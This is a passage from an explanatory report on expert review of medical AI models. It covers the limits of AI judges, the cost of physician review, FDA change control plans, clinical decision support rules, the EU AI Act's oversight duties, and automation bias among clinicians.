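Disagreement between models is a sensible reason to ask an expert, but agreement doesn't show that the models are right. Suppose three models are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong in only one case in 1,000. But models often learn from similar data. If something such as a hospital's label on its X-rays misleads all three in 4% of cases, at least 40 cases in 1,000 would have the same wrong answer, and experts who reviewed only disagreements would never see them. The random sample guards against this because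 it includes cases on which the models agree.

The annotators in ByteDance's process also see the models' answers before they decide. This saves time and is reasonable for ranking those answers, but it can anchor their judgement. For a reference set, experts need to answer each case before they see the models' answers.

### When can an AI model replace the reviewer?

An AI judge can read every draft, which experts can't. *MedXIAOHE* reports that the ByteDance team used one to check image captions because inspecting them all by hand was too expensive. Annotators marked errors such as overlooked findings and wrong identifications in a sample of captions. The team turned these errors into rubrics and trained the judge to score the rest.

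AI judges do well on narrow factual questions. The jury that Grolleau and colleagues tested, for example, matched physicians at finding facts in a summary. Judging which research proposal is better is much harder. Baig and colleagues built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance.

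Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both did very well on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a single model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the errors had simple causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question used to generate them, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. A team using an AI judge should therefore show it each pair in both orders and leave out any information experts would ignore.

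A commenter on LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The results partly support the objection, since Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. But four other leading models did not show the same consistent benefit.

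A bigger problem is that the test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings can predict results poorly, so a model that disagrees with experts could sometimes be right.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgement by its results. Models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended AI research problems, designing one experiment after another while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Designing experiments differs from comparing proposals, and neither test involved medicine. But the contrast is a good reason to test an AI judge against outcomes as well as opinions, where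 outcomes exist.

For our hospital, the safest use of an AI judge is to extend the random sample. Suppose the judge reads all 3,000 drafts and flags 54, or 1.8%, as seriously wrong. In the 300 random drafts, experts found six serious errors. The judge flagged five of those 300 drafts, four correctly and one wrongly. Its count was therefore one too low in 300, or about 0.3 percentage points, which raises the estimate for all the drafts to about 2.1%.

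The judge and the experts differed on only three of the 300 drafts, which makes the corrected estimate about as precise as one based on 600 expert-reviewed drafts. If a poor judge had flagged 15 of the 300 drafts and only five were real errors, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the expert reviews alone. The hospital has to repeat the comparison after every update, because a judge that was accurate on version 7's errors may miss new kinds of errors in version 8.

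### What expert review costs

Published figures for the time and money spent on expert review are rare, and they vary with the difficulty of the judgement. Physicians spent about five and a half minutes per question on ClinAlign's rubrics, and were paid $24 an hour. In *TASTE*, four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every group of five questions. The 45 questions took 90 hours in total and produced 92 usable pairs, or almost an hour per pair. Much of that time went on judgements that the team discarded because the researchers were not confident enough or had scored the two proposals too similarly.

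At ClinAlign's rate, our hospital's 240 hours would cost $5,760 per round. If its physicians cost $150 an hour, each round would cost $36,000, or $12 per draft.

If the hospital can't spare these hours, it should cut the 50 spent on chosen training cases before it cuts the random sample or the release test. Physicians already produce training data whenever they edit a draft, but those edits can't replace an unbiased measurement. The hospital could also release a new version every six months instead of every three. With rounds of the same size, this would halve the hours needed each year, but physicians would have to keep correcting version 7's known errors for three more months.

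## What do regulators require when a model changes in response to feedback?

A hospital can decide for itself whether a new version of a model is good enough to use, but if the model is legally a medical device, its maker may also need a regulator's permission to change it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The maker generally has to file again before making a significant change. A company that retrained its model on feedback every three months might therefore have to file four times a year.

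Most companies avoid the requirements for changing a model by locking it once it is on the market. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI that changes after release, this is generally true of the more than 1,500 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026.

### Changes that FDA authorises in advance

Since 2023, FDA has let a company that applies to sell a device include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make later. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without filing again. Congress has written this option into law, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's current advice for AI devices. The advice is not binding, and companies do not have to have a plan.

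A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each change the company intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the limits a new version must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, describes a hypothetical system that highlights possible cancers during imaging with a special drug. The system's plan allows retraining to speed up detection, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version that processes images 20% faster and is just as accurate can go straight to users. To use a different dose of the drug, the company must file again, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

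### A plan for a model that learns from radiologists

Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected bleeding in the brain on CT scans of adults. Radiologists delete wrong marks and add missing ones, and the company wants to retrain the model on their corrections twice a year. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the same model on new CT scans of adults to find more bleeds, and give every hospital the same new version |
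| Protocol: data | Take corrected scans from at least ten hospitals for training. For testing, use scans that two radiologists have labelled without seeing the model's marks |
| Protocol: retraining | Change the model's weights but not its design or the type of scan it reads |
| Protocol: testing | The 95% confidence interval must lie above 90% for sensitivity and above 85% for specificity |
| Protocol: release | Tell radiologists what has changed and give them the new accuracy figures |
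| Impact assessment | Radiologists may overlook the same faint bleeds as the model, so that its misses return as training labels. The separately labelled test scans would reveal this |

The testing limits in effect require the company to collect enough test scans before it retrains. If a retrained version finds 188 of 200 bleeds, its sensitivity is 94%, but it fails because its confidence interval, 89.8% to 96.5%, starts too low. If it found 376 of 400, also 94%, the interval would start at 91.2% and it would pass. With too few scans, the company may have to withhold a version that is better than the one in use.

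IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, expects every predetermined change control plan to include a way to stop a change that misses its limits from going ahead (*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026). The manufacturer therefore can't release the failed version under the plan and explain later.

| What the company wants to do | Does it need a new submission? |
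|---|---|
| Release a retrained version that meets every limit | No |
| Read scans from another manufacturer's CT machines | Not if the plan covers this |
| Give one hospital a version adapted to its own patients | Not if the plan covers local versions |
| Let the software update itself automatically | Not if the plan covers this, but FDA urges companies to discuss it first |
| Lower the sensitivity limit to 85% | Usually, because this changes the plan |
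| Mark skull fractures as well as bleeds | Yes, because this is a new use |
| Read children's scans | Yes, because FDA authorised the software for adults |

FDA also expects the impact assessment to compare each changed version with the original device. If the company only had to show that each version was at most one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, ten updates over several years could lower sensitivity by ten points without any version failing its test.

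*Fibresolve*, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data was not used in training. For subgroups of patients, the developers checked that it was not materially worse than the previous version. That check works for one update, but over many updates it could let performance in a subgroup slowly decline, which the fixed targets prevent for overall performance.

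### Few devices have a plan

Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports these figures from a study led by Patryk Dabek at Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers call the low use of plans a missed opportunity but did not establish the reasons for it. Many of the companies had applied before they knew exactly what FDA wanted, because it published its final guidance only in December 2024. Others may not have intended to retrain their models. A company that sells a device without a plan also has to file a new submission to add one.

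The figures are counts of plans, so they don't show how many of the 43 devices have been updated or whether any company used experts' corrections to retrain a model.

Even when a device has a plan, its users may not notice an update. About three-quarters of the plans described how the company would tell users about updates. Of these, 70% included changes to the label or instructions, 33% included a message in the software, and 30% included direct contact with users. A radiologist who uses the software every day has little reason to reread its instructions, but she needs to know if the new version makes different mistakes.

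### Software that FDA doesn't regulate as a device

Some tools that advise clinicians need no authorisation at all, so their developers can retrain them without a plan. Under the law that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, clinical notes and treatment guidelines.
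3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct her judgement. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. The main change from earlier policy concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA still thinks such software fails the third condition, but it won't enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". One of FDA's examples is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

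Small differences in what a tool does can put it on one side of the line or the other:

| FDA does not enforce device rules if the software… | FDA regulates it as a device if it… |
|---|---|
| Drafts a summary for a radiology report from the radiologist's own findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicts one in the next 24 hours |
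| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Uses a potassium result from the patient's record | Works out the potassium level from the raw signal of a laboratory instrument |

The hospital's discharge-summary model probably belongs on the left. It works from written notes, the decision is rarely urgent, and FDA's examples of non-devices include software that helps a clinician assemble discharge papers. The hospital could therefore retrain the model every three months without involving FDA, and the hospital's own release tests would be the main protection for patients. Connecting the model to the laboratory system so that it no longer misses potassium results would not change this, but letting it read the scans themselves would.

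Retraining can also stop software from meeting the fourth condition. FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, and by including a warning when patient information is missing. An explanation written for version 7 may be wrong for version 8, so developers need to update it with each release.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates medical AI under the Medical Device Regulation, which applies to medical devices of all kinds, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which adds duties for "high-risk" AI. High-risk AI includes any AI medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group.

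Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The hospital or other user must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 15, which covers accuracy, also addresses feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after release, its makers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. An example of such an output is a draft report in which the model missed a finding and the radiologist didn't correct it. The article requires suitable countermeasures but doesn't prescribe any, though the separately labelled test scans in the plan above could be one. It is less clear whether the duty covers a fixed model that its maker retrains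 and replaces twice a year, although retraining can bring back the same errors.

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts changes the maker defined in advance and documented at the first assessment, much like an American plan. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail the maker must give, and the Medical Device Regulation has no exact equivalent of a substantial modification. A company's description of future retraining could therefore satisfy the AI Act, and the company could still need a new assessment under the Medical Device Regulation.

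In December 2025, the European Commission proposed closing this gap by adding change control plans to the device rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* welcomes the idea but cautions that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee. The Commission's proposal would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where Articles 14 and 15 would no longer apply to them directly.

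The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. Both dates are still ahead in December 2026, so Articles 14 and 15 do not yet bind makers of AI medical devices, though the Medical Device Regulation does. A company planning a release for late 2027 needs to check which date is in force.

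IMDRF warns that some regulators may not accept plans at all, so a company that sells in several countries may need a full review elsewhere for an update that is legal in the United States. Hospitals in different countries could end up using different versions of the same product.

### Research tools that never reach a patient

A program that proposes molecules for chemists to judge is not a medical device in either system, because nobody uses it to diagnose or treat a patient. The AI Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Chemists' answers can therefore retrain such a program every day without a regulator's involvement. Regulators get involved when a company wants to test the resulting drug in people, and they examine the evidence about the drug.

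The rules change when a research tool starts to affect care. A hospital can test a diagnostic model in silent mode without affecting anyone's treatment, but once clinicians consult its predictions about their own patients, the hospital has to consider whether the model is a medical device. The AI Act's exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and clinical studies of medical devices have their own rules.

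A company may also want to try a retrained version on patients before releasing it. An FDA official said in the webinar that most such studies would probably pose no significant risk and so would not need the agency's permission, though the company would still have to work with the hospital's ethics board. He added that a change risky enough to need permission probably wouldn't be suitable for a plan.

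### Do the rules freeze models?

Critics say that the cost of reassessment discourages improvement. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that this cost often leads European manufacturers to sell models that don't change. The AI Act may add to the expense. Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, cite estimates of up to €29,277 a year for each AI system, plus €16,800 to €23,000 for certification. These are forecasts from a study of the Act's likely impact. The annual figure is close to the cost of one round of expert review at the invented hospital, if its physicians cost $150 an hour. A large company could easily afford it, but a start-up with several products might not be able to.

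Regulators have good reason to require tests before each release, because an update meant to improve a model can make it worse. Jeong and colleagues, for example, found that training models on raw edits made them less accurate.

But keeping a model fixed is not safe either, because its performance can decline, as it did in the systems that Kopanitsa followed. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's database of harmful events can't capture a gradual decline, because it isn't an event that anyone has to report. So a company needs permission to improve its model significantly, but may face little pressure to fix a model that is slowly getting worse.

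Change control plans reduce the first problem, though judging by the American figures, most companies probably still won't update their models. A company can plan to retrain on more scans, but experts often find unexpected problems, and the plan may not cover the fixes. The HACHI team, for example, discovered diagnoses hidden in the notes of transferred patients.

Generative AI makes planning even harder. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists several ways these devices can change, including new instructions, new safeguards and a different method of looking up information. A company could therefore change its product substantially in response to feedback without retraining the model. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for views on these devices but sets no new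 policy.

One option under discussion is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA will readily make this trade, because it has long been able to do so for other devices and has been reluctant. The trade would suit feedback loops well, but only if someone acts on the monitoring results. A regulator that approved a device on weaker evidence and then failed to enforce the monitoring would leave patients worse off than under the present rules.

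### Is a human reviewer enough?

Another criticism is that the rules rely too much on the person who checks the output. In the United States, software can be exempt from FDA regulation partly because clinicians can review its recommendations. FDA recognises automation bias and excludes urgent decisions from the exemption, because a clinician with too little time is more likely to follow the software. But more time may not be enough, since it made no difference to how often the pathology experts gave up correct judgements.

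FDA's condition also concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible. Developers may need to test whether users can understand the basis for a recommendation, but they don't have to show that users catch wrong ones. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the January 2026 guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). That aim is reasonable for drug-interaction warnings and vaccination reminders, but harder to defend for a model that writes fluent summaries and is nearly always right, because reviewers easily miss its rare errors.

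The AI Act relies less on the reviewer, because it requires accuracy, good data and risk management as well as oversight. Still, Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not protect them, since faulty advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan who were trained in AI. Bignami and colleagues recommend human review as a safeguard against automation bias, although reviewers are themselves prone to it.

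The question will soon matter for radiology, where FDA gave "breakthrough" status in 2026 to at least two generative systems that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists to check. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* names them as Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Breakthrough status speeds up development and review but is not permission to sell. Before authorising such a system, FDA could ask what share of planted errors radiologists catch when they use it, and ask again after each major update.
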